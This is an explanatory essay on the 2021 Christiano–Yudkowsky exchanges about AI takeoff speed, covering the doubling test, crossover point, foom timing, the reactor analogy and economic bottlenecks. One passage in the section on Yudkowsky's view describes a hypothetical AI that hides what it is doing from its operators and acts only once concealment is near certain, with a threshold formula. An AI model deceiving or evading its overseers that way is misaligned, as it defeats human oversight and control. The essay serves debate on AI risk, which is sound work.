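# The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky exchanges on AI takeoff: gradual trends against abrupt precedents

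## What were the 2021 exchanges about?

The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky exchanges are a series of written conversations about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will go from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Paul Christiano expected a steep but continuous climb, in which each generation of AI matters a great deal before a better one replaces it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly ordinary until some AI crossed a threshold, and that very little time would remain after that. They held most of the argument on a Discord server in autumn 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022.

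### The people and the order of events

Christiano and Yudkowsky both worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Christiano had just left OpenAI to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence for about two decades. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing for a halt to its development, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ajeya Cotra, who joined for the second round, was a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy and had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She later led the foundation's grant-making on technical AI safety.

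Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing over *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), an essay Christiano had posted on his blog on 24 February 2018. In it, he argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) before anybody builds AGI itself, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky, whom he debated in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff.

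On 14 September 2021, at the request of another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in the chat, from about 5 p.m. until 9:30 p.m. His commentary is not calm, as he admitted at the end, when he said he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. Christiano joined at 10:15 p.m., said that Yudkowsky's views had been more wrong than right about 2015–2020, and offered to bet on 2025. They argued until past midnight. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the commentary and the live argument.

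In the second round, on 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discuss a wider range of topics, and Cotra spends much of her time restating each man's position until the other can recognise it. A third log, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), opens on 19 October with a one-line comment from Yudkowsky sharing what he calls an iota of evidence for Christiano's view. On 3 November, Yudkowsky offers what he sees as evidence against that view, a program called EfficientZero that learned Atari video games from very little play, and they argue about it into the next day. According to MIRI's (2021) index, this log runs to 27 November and ends with a discussion of the evolution of human intelligence.

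MIRI deliberately left the transcripts raw, and they are hard to read. Bensinger edited and posted the series, *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Bensinger, 2021), and occasionally corrected it. For example, Cotra says Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom by 2030 above two-thirds, but Bensinger later added a note that this rests on a misunderstanding and is not Yudkowsky's forecast.

Some of the most quoted forecasts come from the comment threads under the published posts rather than from the chats. Christiano and Yudkowsky kept arguing in those threads, and readers joined in. There the two gave numerical forecasts of when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students, and began to argue in earnest about whether the language model GPT-3 broke a trend. One reader of the September log recommended a comment exchange between the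 two to anyone who found the transcripts too long and difficult.

### What "takeoff" means, and why "slow" is a poor word

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano thinks slightly weaker AI with nearly as large effects will come years before very powerful AI (the *gradual view*). Yudkowsky thinks AI may cross a threshold and change everything, even though no earlier system had a comparable effect (the *abrupt view*). The participants mostly call gradual takeoff "slow" or "soft" and abrupt takeoff "fast" or "hard".

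Some other vocabulary recurs throughout. *Foom* is the participants' word for very fast growth in an AI's ability through improving itself. A *discontinuity* is a jump above an established trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate: if chess programs have been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one adds 500 overnight, that is a discontinuity of ten years. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. (Much of the quarrel comes down to whether AI belongs with semiconductors and solar panels or with the first atomic bomb.)

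Christiano's essay distinguishes gradual from abrupt takeoff with the *doubling test*. Takeoff is gradual if world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. "Complete" means that the four years must be over before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, nearly every takeoff would pass, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, barring a slump on either side. Let Y(t) be world output at time t, and let s be the start of the first one-year doubling, so that Y(s + 1) ≥ 2Y(s). Takeoff is gradual if Y(t + 4) ≥ 2Y(t) for some t with t + 4 ≤ s.

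If output grows by 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years, it doubles over those four years, since 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 is just over 2. The takeoff is gradual if growth then rises to 50 percent the next year and 100 percent the year after, whereas a jump straight from 4 percent to 100 percent would be abrupt.

Both paths are fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4 percent, which means a doubling roughly every twenty years, and he told Yudkowsky that most people would call a four-year doubling the end times. In a passage quoted in the online discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Christiano said that AI that is merely very powerful might produce growth of 50 percent a year, and that he expected the move from there to 100 percent to take years rather than months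 or decades.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That still counts as gradual in this debate. Christiano argued for the gradual side but gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

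### Sooner than what?

Christiano also says in the essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, and has it sooner. He was measuring from the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If takeoff is gradual, weaker systems have already transformed the economy by then, whereas if it is abrupt, the years just before look much like any others.

Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous. He objected that the arrival of superintelligence is not a fixed date to measure from, because the date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, and people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect large effects to come later after 2021. To use invented dates, a gradual takeoff might transform the economy in 2040 and produce superintelligence in 2045, while an abrupt one might have little effect until superintelligence arrives in 2032. The economic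 transformation in the gradual case would then come five years before superintelligence in that case, but eight years after superintelligence in the abrupt case.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right about timing, and a reply Christiano gave later that night rather supports him. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's entire output) by 2025, his prediction was wrong. The gradual view needs time for the intermediate stages, so very early superintelligence counts against it. But Christiano's wording was fine for his purpose, which was to describe the sort of world the most dangerous systems will arrive in.

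Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth. The essay describes fast takeoff as growth accelerating from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky instead mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 percent and then everybody to die within seconds, with no boom beforehand. He was willing to accept the doubling test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, and on those terms he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first. Nobody would survive to see the test settled in his favour, though people could see it settled in Christiano's, which is one of several reasons why the two struggled to find a bet.

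### What both accepted

Christiano, too, thought AI was dangerous. In September he told Yudkowsky that he worried more about AI than about bioengineering, because wiping out humanity with a pathogen takes deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas people could end up building new competitors with different goals simply by failing to prevent it. He considered this danger almost unrelated to takeoff speed, except that a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful. When Yudkowsky predicted that even Christiano would be dismayed by the state of alignment near the end, Christiano put the chance of that at maybe 50 percent. Yudkowsky granted several of the essay's scenarios for the sake of argument and answered that everyone still dies in them.

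Takeoff speed does change the amount of warning. In Christiano's essay, incredibly powerful AI emerges into a world where crazy things are already happening and everyone is probably alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would help much. He pointed to Covid, then in its second year. The world was in some sense frightened, yet rich countries were not scrambling to build more vaccine factories.

They also agreed that weaker systems come first, in some sense. Yudkowsky said so repeatedly in his commentary, usually sharply. He wrote that there was an almost-critical nuclear pile one hour before the first one that sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. He also said that after any takeoff, however abrupt, somebody would look back and find systems that foreshadowed the final one. Finding a precursor after the fact therefore doesn't show which view is right.

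Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected most trends to continue for the next few years. In the comments under the first log, Yudkowsky called this a basic problem for the debate. He expected business as usual until a sharp end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end, so both would forecast the near future by extending whatever straight trend lines were available. Christiano accepted that their near-term forecasts might coincide but thought they probably didn't. He added that if they did, Yudkowsky could not claim five years later that the world had looked the way he said it would.

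### The question that divides them

Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what the precursors to a world-ending AI would do and how early they would do it. Christiano held that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a world-ending prototype. Yudkowsky thought that a system with 95 percent of the technology might have less than a tenth of the impact.

Cotra got them closest to a precise statement about timing. On 21 September she asked how likely each thought it was that AI would go from subhuman to superhuman in as little as two hours, or as much as two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, arguing that an AI able to foom in two hours must come after one able to foom in two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but disputed that the two-year system would clearly come *more than two years* before the two-hour one.

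That condition matters because a slower system that appears only a year ahead would make no difference. If it takes two years to foom, it will be only halfway through when the faster system arrives and fooms in two hours. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to foom falls smoothly, perhaps halving each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on that curve the slower system would appear about thirteen years before the faster one, far longer than the two years it would take to foom. He suspected that Yudkowsky did not believe in this curve, and instead imagined a critical range in which AI passes quickly from hardly fooming to fooming very fast.

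Cotra described the disagreement in terms of how long AI systems would take to foom if left to themselves. That time is infinite for present systems, which would never foom, but at some point it becomes finite. She took Yudkowsky to expect it to drop straight to something small, and Christiano to expect it to drop to something large and keep falling from there. Christiano said this was probably the main important disagreement.

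## Why did Christiano expect AI to follow gradual trends?

Christiano's case in *Takeoff speeds* rests mainly on the claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would also transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He spends most of the essay defending this claim. In the log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky calls it a massively invalid step.

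### Usefulness and profit

People who build AI want it to be useful. When people try to improve a quantity directly, they take each improvement as soon as they find it, so the quantity tends to rise in small steps. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can jump as a side effect of something else. Christiano used this distinction to address the most obvious counterexample, the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution selected for reproductive success, not technological ability, so technological ability could rise sharply without breaking any trend in what was being selected for. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* pointed out that this argument doesn't require developers to have more foresight than evolution, because progress would still be continuous as long as they judged each system by how useful it was.

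Christiano also made the argument in terms of probability. Suppose you give one chance in four to his explanation that usefulness leapt in our ancestors only because nothing was selecting for it. If the explanation is right, the human leap is no surprise, even if intelligence improves like any ordinary technology. So the leap can favour "intelligence is special" over "intelligence is ordinary" by at most four to one. That limit depends entirely on the starting probability, and at one in a hundred it would be a hundred to one. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high starting probability.

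Christiano also argued that if somebody can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train one that could merely transform the world, and make absurd profits for those six months. Similarly, a military rival could have spent less, sooner, and used a smaller advantage to take your stuff. Astral Codex Ten puts the argument more casually, saying that if you can build a cool thing now, you could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier, and it would still have been pretty cool.

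Yudkowsky doubted that these profits would exist. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that did the design in an hour would earn very little. He thought greater cleverness would be profitable only if it was enough to get around the bureaucracy. Christiano answered with a list of things that regulators mostly leave alone: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. That seems a good answer for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't address another of Yudkowsky's objections, that the argument assumes the earlier builder can control what they have built. A developer who can't may have a powerful system and earn nothing from it.

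### Why money should use up the jumps

Large jumps need easy gains that nobody has taken yet, and Christiano expected heavy spending to use these up. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its makers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this would happen all the time to individual projects, but he didn't expect it at the frontier, where the leading teams already know such techniques.

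Christiano saw long, slow progress in translation, self-driving cars and image recognition. He thought the big jumps came in areas where few people worked because the results didn't matter much. He explained AlphaGo's jump in the same way, saying that a large lab had entered a field of lone programmers. He expected AI to be among the world's most crowded fields by the time it could transform the world. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before AI reached that point.

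Christiano's rough rule was that he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X. If people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year, he wouldn't be very surprised. He would find it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year, let alone if they spent $100 million and took over the world.

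Christiano's forecast therefore includes steady spending, as he said. If total research spending to date were $100 billion and people then spent $1 trillion in a single year, his view would become more like Yudkowsky's.

### The crossover point

The *crossover point* is when AI contributes as much to further AI progress as human researchers do. If the two contributions simply add up, the field then moves at twice its old speed. Christiano described it to Yudkowsky in roughly those terms, as the point when AI makes humans and AI together twice as good at further progress. He meant the output of the entire field, including all the real bottlenecks.

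Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky give the sequence he had in mind for a simple case in which AI replaces the human researchers outright. Successive doublings of AI output take 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, and then, once AI takes over the research, 6 months, 3 months and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the time after the takeover adds up to

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 year.

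AI output can double an unlimited number of times in that one year. Let A be AI output as a multiple of its level at the takeover, and let t be the years since. Then A = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, and infinite at the end of the year. This is hyperbolic growth, which Christiano's essay also expects. The tenth doubling would take less than nine hours. Some physical limit would stop the process before the year ended, but a gradual takeoff of this kind clearly ends in something that looks a lot like foom.

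The acceleration counts as gradual because it starts from the speed at which human researchers were already going, so the first doubling under AI control takes half a year. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its abilities in 10 seconds, and not when doubling took a year. He compared this to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast by the time it overtook biological evolution. The more obvious prediction is that culture overtakes evolution when it is just as fast. There should also be signs beforehand. If AI's contribution to research had been doubling every year, it would have been half the human contribution a year before the crossover, and an eighth of it three years before.

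Yudkowsky objected to the idea that AI progress has a measurable speed. He had a vague feeling that it was faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what exactly had been faster. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and how quickly the quality of the output (or the revenue) rises when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

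Christiano conceded more than one exception. He thought that humans and AI together would outpace AI alone for a while, because each would be better at different things. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was one in which AI replaced humans outright and earlier systems had no effect on the physical economy. Software would improve explosively first, and the effects on the physical world would come essentially afterwards. He considered this scenario coherent but rather unlikely. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and then one day became willing.

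Steady progress in AI could also fail the doubling test, because the test measures world output. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI's part can grow steadily for years and barely show in the total until it is about to dominate. Suppose world output is 100, AI accounts for 1 of that, and everything else grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's part triples every year, output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff is gradual. If AI's part quadruples every year, output runs 100, 106, 121, 172, 367. The last step is more than a doubling, and no four-year doubling has finished by then, so the takeoff is abrupt by Christiano's criterion even though AI progress is smooth. His expectation of a gradual takeoff therefore depends on AI's contribution not growing much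 faster than the yearly doublings he talked about.

### Two years before two hours

Christiano's other example was his guess that the time an AI needs to foom halves about once a year. In the September log of Yudkowsky and Christiano, he makes the argument without giving a rate. He says that if one AI can foom in a day, then years earlier another AI could foom in a month, so the earlier one would have foomed first.

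His guess gives a more exact answer. Start the clock when the first AI appears that needs two years.

| Years until the AI appears | Time it needs to foom | When it would finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | year 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 17 months | year 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 year | year 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 months | year 2.5 |
| 5 | 23 days | year 5.1 |
| 13 | about 2 hours | year 13.0 |

The first AI to finish appears after about half a year and needs about seventeen months. It finishes some eleven years before the two-hour system exists. In general, the first AI to finish needs about 1.4 times the halving time, so if the curve halves every year, the first foom lasts well over a year. For a two-hour foom to come first, the time needed would have to halve about every 83 minutes. That is hardly a trend, and it is close to the sudden threshold Yudkowsky believed in.

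This argument assumes that somebody runs the slower system and that the curve exists, but the evidence for the curve is thin. Cotra asked whether present systems would foom in any finite time. Christiano thought that building an AI that could do so would be a big engineering project, which nobody was attempting because the result would be uselessly slow. If the time to foom halves every year, it falls by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, over thirty years. An AI in 2021 should then take about three million years to do what its 2051 counterpart could do in a day. Yudkowsky didn't believe that GPT-3 would foom even if it had 2³⁰ times as long to think as the systems of thirty years later.

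Christiano agreed that GPT-3 wouldn't foom, since it would finish one web page and start on the next. He accepted that asking how much computing power foom would need made no sense below some minimum, which he thought probably wasn't hard to reach. His curve therefore starts at that minimum, and he had no measurements beyond it. He did have related data showing that the computing power needed to train a program to a fixed standard of image recognition had been halving in a little over a year. He expected the computing power needed for foom to fall more slowly, though better hardware would also shorten the time.

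Tom Davidson later made a comparable assumption explicit. His report for Open Philanthropy assumes that *some* amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, although the amount is highly uncertain and enormous compared with actual training runs. If you accept this, you can ask how fast the required amount falls and how fast the available amount rises. Someone who thinks the algorithms of 2020 could not have produced AGI with any amount of computing power would reject the premise of these questions.

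### Moravec's two dates

Christiano trusted curves like these because he read history as showing that trend extrapolation works extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. He told Yudkowsky that the best quick test of a prediction is whether it extrapolates a trend and how far ahead it reaches. Cotra said that Christiano forecast AI by working out how much progress in hardware and software people get for a given effort, estimating how the effort will grow, and projecting forward. He expected this method to get more reliable as the field grew, because each advance would matter less and the surprises would average out.

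Yudkowsky had seen trend extrapolation work for solar power and computer chips, but he distrusted using a trend to draw conclusions about something else. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Moravec predicted the growth of computing power very well but failed completely when he used it to date human-equivalent AI, which he put at 2010 or 2012. Christiano remembered the date as about 2030, so they looked it up.

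Moravec estimated, partly from the work the human retina does, that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at the current rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Christiano and colleagues also mention one passage in which Moravec predicts human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, and another in which he predicts robots with superhuman reasoning in 50 years.

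Yudkowsky took 2010, the supercomputer date, as Moravec's real prediction, because if the hardware for a human mind exists then, somebody will use it. He supposed that on first reading he had dismissed the 2030 figure as an extrapolation past the point where the model breaks down. Cotra thought Moravec meant 2030, the date for a cheap computer, as a rough way of allowing for researchers' need for machines they can experiment with. Christiano thought Moravec plainly wasn't predicting human-level AI for 2010 in the book, though he admitted that the reason for waiting for the cheap computer didn't make much sense on its face. Yudkowsky kept to his reading, and his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published that December, opens with an imaginary Moravec who projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts".

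Christiano seems to have been right about what Moravec predicted, since "40 years" is hard to read any other way. But the episode supports Yudkowsky's more general worry. Going from $10 million to $1,000 is a factor of 10,000, which takes about twenty years on Moravec's line, so each factor of ten in the price moves the predicted date by about five years. The trend doesn't determine which price to use. Somebody looking back can pick a price that makes Moravec look prescient or foolish, and the trend in computing power held either way. Yudkowsky expected the same thing after any takeoff. He said that if anybody survived, somebody would draw a hyperbolic curve through the last three years of data and announce that everything had gone according to trend.

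This doesn't touch a forecaster who names the quantity and the threshold in advance. Christiano was offering to do that.

### Did he argue for smoothness or assume it?

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was to the essay's structure. Christiano goes through the arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time, explains why each might fail, and treats smooth progress as the default. Yudkowsky called this a filibuster. He said one could write the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and finding flaws in the arguments for a slow one.

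Yudkowsky also thought that the supposed default was a very specific claim. For the doubling test to support Christiano, there has to be an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI. It also has to arrive at least four years before anyone finds the more general kind. The claim therefore needs an account of what this AI would be like and why nobody would add the missing abilities sooner. He complained that people on Christiano's side never described such an AI.

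The charge is partly fair. Christiano does give reasons for expecting steady progress: developers aim at usefulness, earlier systems would be profitable, and heavy investment uses up the easy gains. But these reasons mostly show that weaker systems will come first and will matter. They are much less help in judging whether those systems will come years or weeks before stronger ones. His expectation of years comes from the doubling times he discussed in the chats, which are based on extrapolating present rates. Yudkowsky also complained that the essay doesn't discuss particular technologies that progressed smoothly. Christiano named some in the chat a week later, including early computers, cars, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing. Astral Codex Ten, explaining Christiano's view to a wider audience, took its examples from the researcher Katja Grace and the blog Nintil.

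Yudkowsky suggested that people who like smooth graphs were seeking out industries that have them. Christiano denied that anyone had handpicked the examples, saying that his side had looked at every case they could find and almost nothing resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI. He asked for an example other than nuclear weapons. A reader of the first log added that a gradual takeoff doesn't require every innovation to be tiny. It can include many billion-dollar breakthroughs by different companies, as long as no single one delivers both 30 percent growth and Dyson spheres.

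Christiano's main answer was an offer to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. In the comments he said that he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers with surprisingly large effects or labs that failed to invest in bigger models, but that he saw a good deal more evidence for his own. He wanted the bets on record partly to correct for his own hindsight bias.

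## Why did Yudkowsky expect an abrupt break?

Yudkowsky's central argument was that a precursor could contain 95 percent of the technology of a world-ending AI but have less than 10 percent of its impact. So even if Christiano was right that precursors would be built first, the impact on the world could still be abrupt.

### From technology to impact

Technology must produce ability before it can have an impact, and Yudkowsky argued that ability need not grow in proportion to technology. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the intelligence of a later system with all 20. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go even though it consisted mostly of standard parts, if you count things like matrix multiplication. He also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin,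 had all but one of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions, implying that none existed.

Yudkowsky also saw many thresholds between an AI's ability and its impact. His main example was an AI that wants to do something its operators would stop. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, the operators would catch it, so it waits until it can hide everything before it acts.

Let p be the chance that the AI gets away with it, G what it gains if it does, and L what it loses if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, which means p must exceed a threshold of L/(G + L). If L is 99 times G, the AI does nothing until p passes 0.99. Its behaviour therefore changes all at once, even if its skill at concealment has risen steadily for years.

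The operators may also have reasons to wait. Yudkowsky imagined people whose AI could design impressive but not decisive nanotechnology. They might keep quiet about it, since a demonstration would draw unwelcome attention and wouldn't save the world. He also thought operators could mistake a warning for good news, because an AI that partly understood its situation would start avoiding actions they disliked, and most of them would be delighted.

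Yudkowsky meant these stories as counterexamples, in which a precursor has most of the technology and little of the impact, and he didn't want readers to treat any one of them as central to his view. They work well against the claim that similar technology *must* have similar effects. But Christiano said later that night that he had no strong view about which systems would contain 90 percent of the technology. His claim was about what earlier systems could do, and he thought there ought to be precedents if strange prototypes often jump from doing nothing to doing something huge. A few counterexamples aren't enough to establish how often such jumps happen.

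The 95 percent figure is also ambiguous, because Yudkowsky used it both for shared insights and for shared code, which are not the same.

### The reactor example

Christiano argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that even simple, continuous models of self-improvement don't behave that way, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. He said there is a huge gap between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

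When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines the effective multiplication factor as the number of neutrons produced in one generation divided by the number absorbed or lost. Call this factor k. A pile that starts with N neutrons has N × kⁿ of them after n generations. Over 10,000 generations,

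0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, and 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000.

If both piles start with a million neutrons, the first ends up with about 45 and the second with 22 billion. The factors differ by 0.2 percent, and the results differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. At the rate in the IAEA's explanation, ten million generations a second, all this takes a thousandth of a second. (A real reactor at 1.001 is much tamer and takes minutes, because a small share of its neutrons come out seconds late.)

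If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to slightly less than one further improvement, the process dies out, but if each leads to slightly more than one, the improvements multiply. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason he expected a world-ending AI to arrive without a comparable predecessor. Christiano called this and similar models bonkers and said he would love to bet about them.

The reactor argument is easy to confuse with a different one about nuclear weapons, but the history of bombs does not support it. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) points out that the reactor analogy concerns a single pile going from inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power from TNT to the atomic bomb came from switching between two natural energy sources of very different scales, and she saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI.

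A reader of the September log objected that a nuclear pile has two variables: the amount of fissile material, which sets the multiplication factor, and the number of neutrons, which grows explosively. Neutrons don't make more uranium, but a self-improving AI's ability seems to act as both variables. Anyone using the analogy has to say which quantity people raise slowly from outside and which one then explodes. Perhaps the first is the quality of the design and the second is the stock of improvements, but Yudkowsky didn't specify.

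The reactor also gives Christiano more to work with than it seems to at first. Suppose that each improvement made by people leads an AI to find k more, that each of those leads to another k, and so on. While k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.5, each human improvement turns into two, so the AI is contributing as much as the humans are, which is Christiano's crossover point. At 0.9 each human improvement turns into ten, and at 0.99 into a hundred. A system that gradually approaches the threshold therefore has enormous effects before it gets there. How fast k will rise can't be worked out from this arithmetic. The takeoff looks like Christiano's if k takes five years to go from 0.5 to 1, and like Yudkowsky's if one new idea moves it from 0.1 to 1.5. The calculation treats k as fixed while the improvements come in. If they raise k, the last stretch goes faster.

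Yudkowsky said that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He took the equivalent for AI to be a month, or possibly an hour, between mediocre and great self-improvement.

If you shrink the roughly four billion years of life on Earth to the 65 years of AI research up to 2021, 10,000 years becomes about an hour and a half, and the two million years since *Homo erectus*, an early human species, become about twelve days. But this assumes that AI research will follow the same proportions as evolution, which is a large part of what Christiano disputed.

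### An economy that turns improvements away

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended. This was partly because world output is the sum of a vast number of things, and most products pass through several stages that can each hold up the rest. Greatly improving one stage therefore barely changes the total. He thought an AI that built its own nanotechnology could escape these bottlenecks because it wouldn't need the rest of the economy.

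He also thought governments and companies would refuse most of what AI offered. Flawless machine translation might come years before AGI, but the barriers to trade and migration mostly aren't about language. A car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless on today's roads. It could be very valuable in a new city that allowed only such cars and fenced everything else out, but nobody was building those cities.

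Yudkowsky compares successive AI systems to chimps, then village idiots, then weird immigrants, and says the economy won't accept much input from any of them (Christiano and colleagues). He expects that the AGI will finally start its own economy.

This would turn steady gains in ability into a jump in profits. Yudkowsky's example was digital money. Making e-gold, an early digital currency, 10 percent better was no use, he said, because e-gold was already illegal. Someone had to be clever enough to invent Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to grow.

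Cotra objected that companies were already using AI where no regulator stood in the way. Google was using machine learning to divide work among its chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's coding system, for routine work. She expected large gains in chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Yudkowsky thought the gains from dividing work among chips would soon reach their limit. He thought a much better Codex could spread further, but he suspected that even ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much. He admitted he could easily be wrong about that.

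Christiano didn't understand why Yudkowsky kept bringing up houses and healthcare, which would be slow under anybody's account. He was more interested in the industry that makes computing hardware, builds data centres and mines the materials for both. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that if making computing power were 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled, it would start to feel like part of a foom, even though total output would rise by less than 10 percent. If whole chip-manufacturing cycles could take in much more AI work, with no other bottleneck, he thought they would play a bigger role than he usually imagined.

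Yudkowsky's forecast for world output depends heavily on government policy, as he more or less said himself. He found it very plausible that in a world like ours, but with open borders and no limits on housing or medical supply, output would double before AGI hit hard, though maybe not within four years. The argument from regulation explains why gradual progress in AI might not show up in the growth figures, but it gives no reason to think that AI's abilities will jump.

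### Secrets inside a crowded field

A day after the live argument, Yudkowsky added an objection to Christiano's picture of investment. The investor Peter Thiel has a theory that innovation slowed because people stopped believing in *secrets*, meaning discoverable things that few people know yet. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's picture required a world with no secrets about AGI, where everyone already knows the key path and how well it pays, so nobody can spend $1 billion on it before somebody else has spent $100 million.

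Yudkowsky had written fiction set in a world where factories for Covid vaccines would have been ready before the pandemic, because somebody would have foreseen the profit. He said he would like to live in that world, but that the real one isn't like that.

Yudkowsky thought the history of technology showed that decisive work often happens outside the most heavily funded part of a field, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile. A trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the system that matters is developed elsewhere. He allowed that AGI could come from the heavily funded work, and that historians may just prefer stories in which breakthroughs don't, but he objected to treating that path as the default. Even in a heavily funded field, he added, the chipmaker TSMC had kept an advantage despite its competitors spending billions.

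Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) contains a more specific version, from 5 November, in which a laboratory publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement in training. Somebody adapts it to a different project, and that project's system can now learn usefully as it goes along, which it couldn't do at all before. Researchers watching the usual benchmarks would have no reason to be alarmed. Yudkowsky thought events were more likely to get out of control this way, when an impossible step became possible but expensive, than through a tenfold gain in efficiency.

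The day before, Yudkowsky had asked Christiano whether his view required the research leading to world-shaking AI to be in the mainstream. Christiano said his view definitely depended on something like that. He expected far more work on anything close to such AI than there was on language models in 2021. He thought the approach didn't have to be the most profitable way of doing anything yet, because a method within a factor of four of the best would already attract plenty of excited people.

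So Christiano's view allows for many secrets, as long as no single one is overwhelming. One reader made this point, saying that many billion-dollar breakthroughs are compatible with a gradual takeoff. Thirty discoveries that each raise world output by 1 percent would together raise it by about 35 percent, and no one company would be responsible for most of the increase. This argument fails if one of the thirty also pushes self-improvement past its threshold, because that discovery's effect wouldn't stay at 1 percent.

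A commenter on the November log raised a harder problem for Christiano, arguing that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly you define it. The field of powered aeroplanes was arguably uncrowded when the Wright brothers started, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After an abrupt takeoff, a defender of the gradual view could always say that AI was crowded but "Technology X" wasn't.

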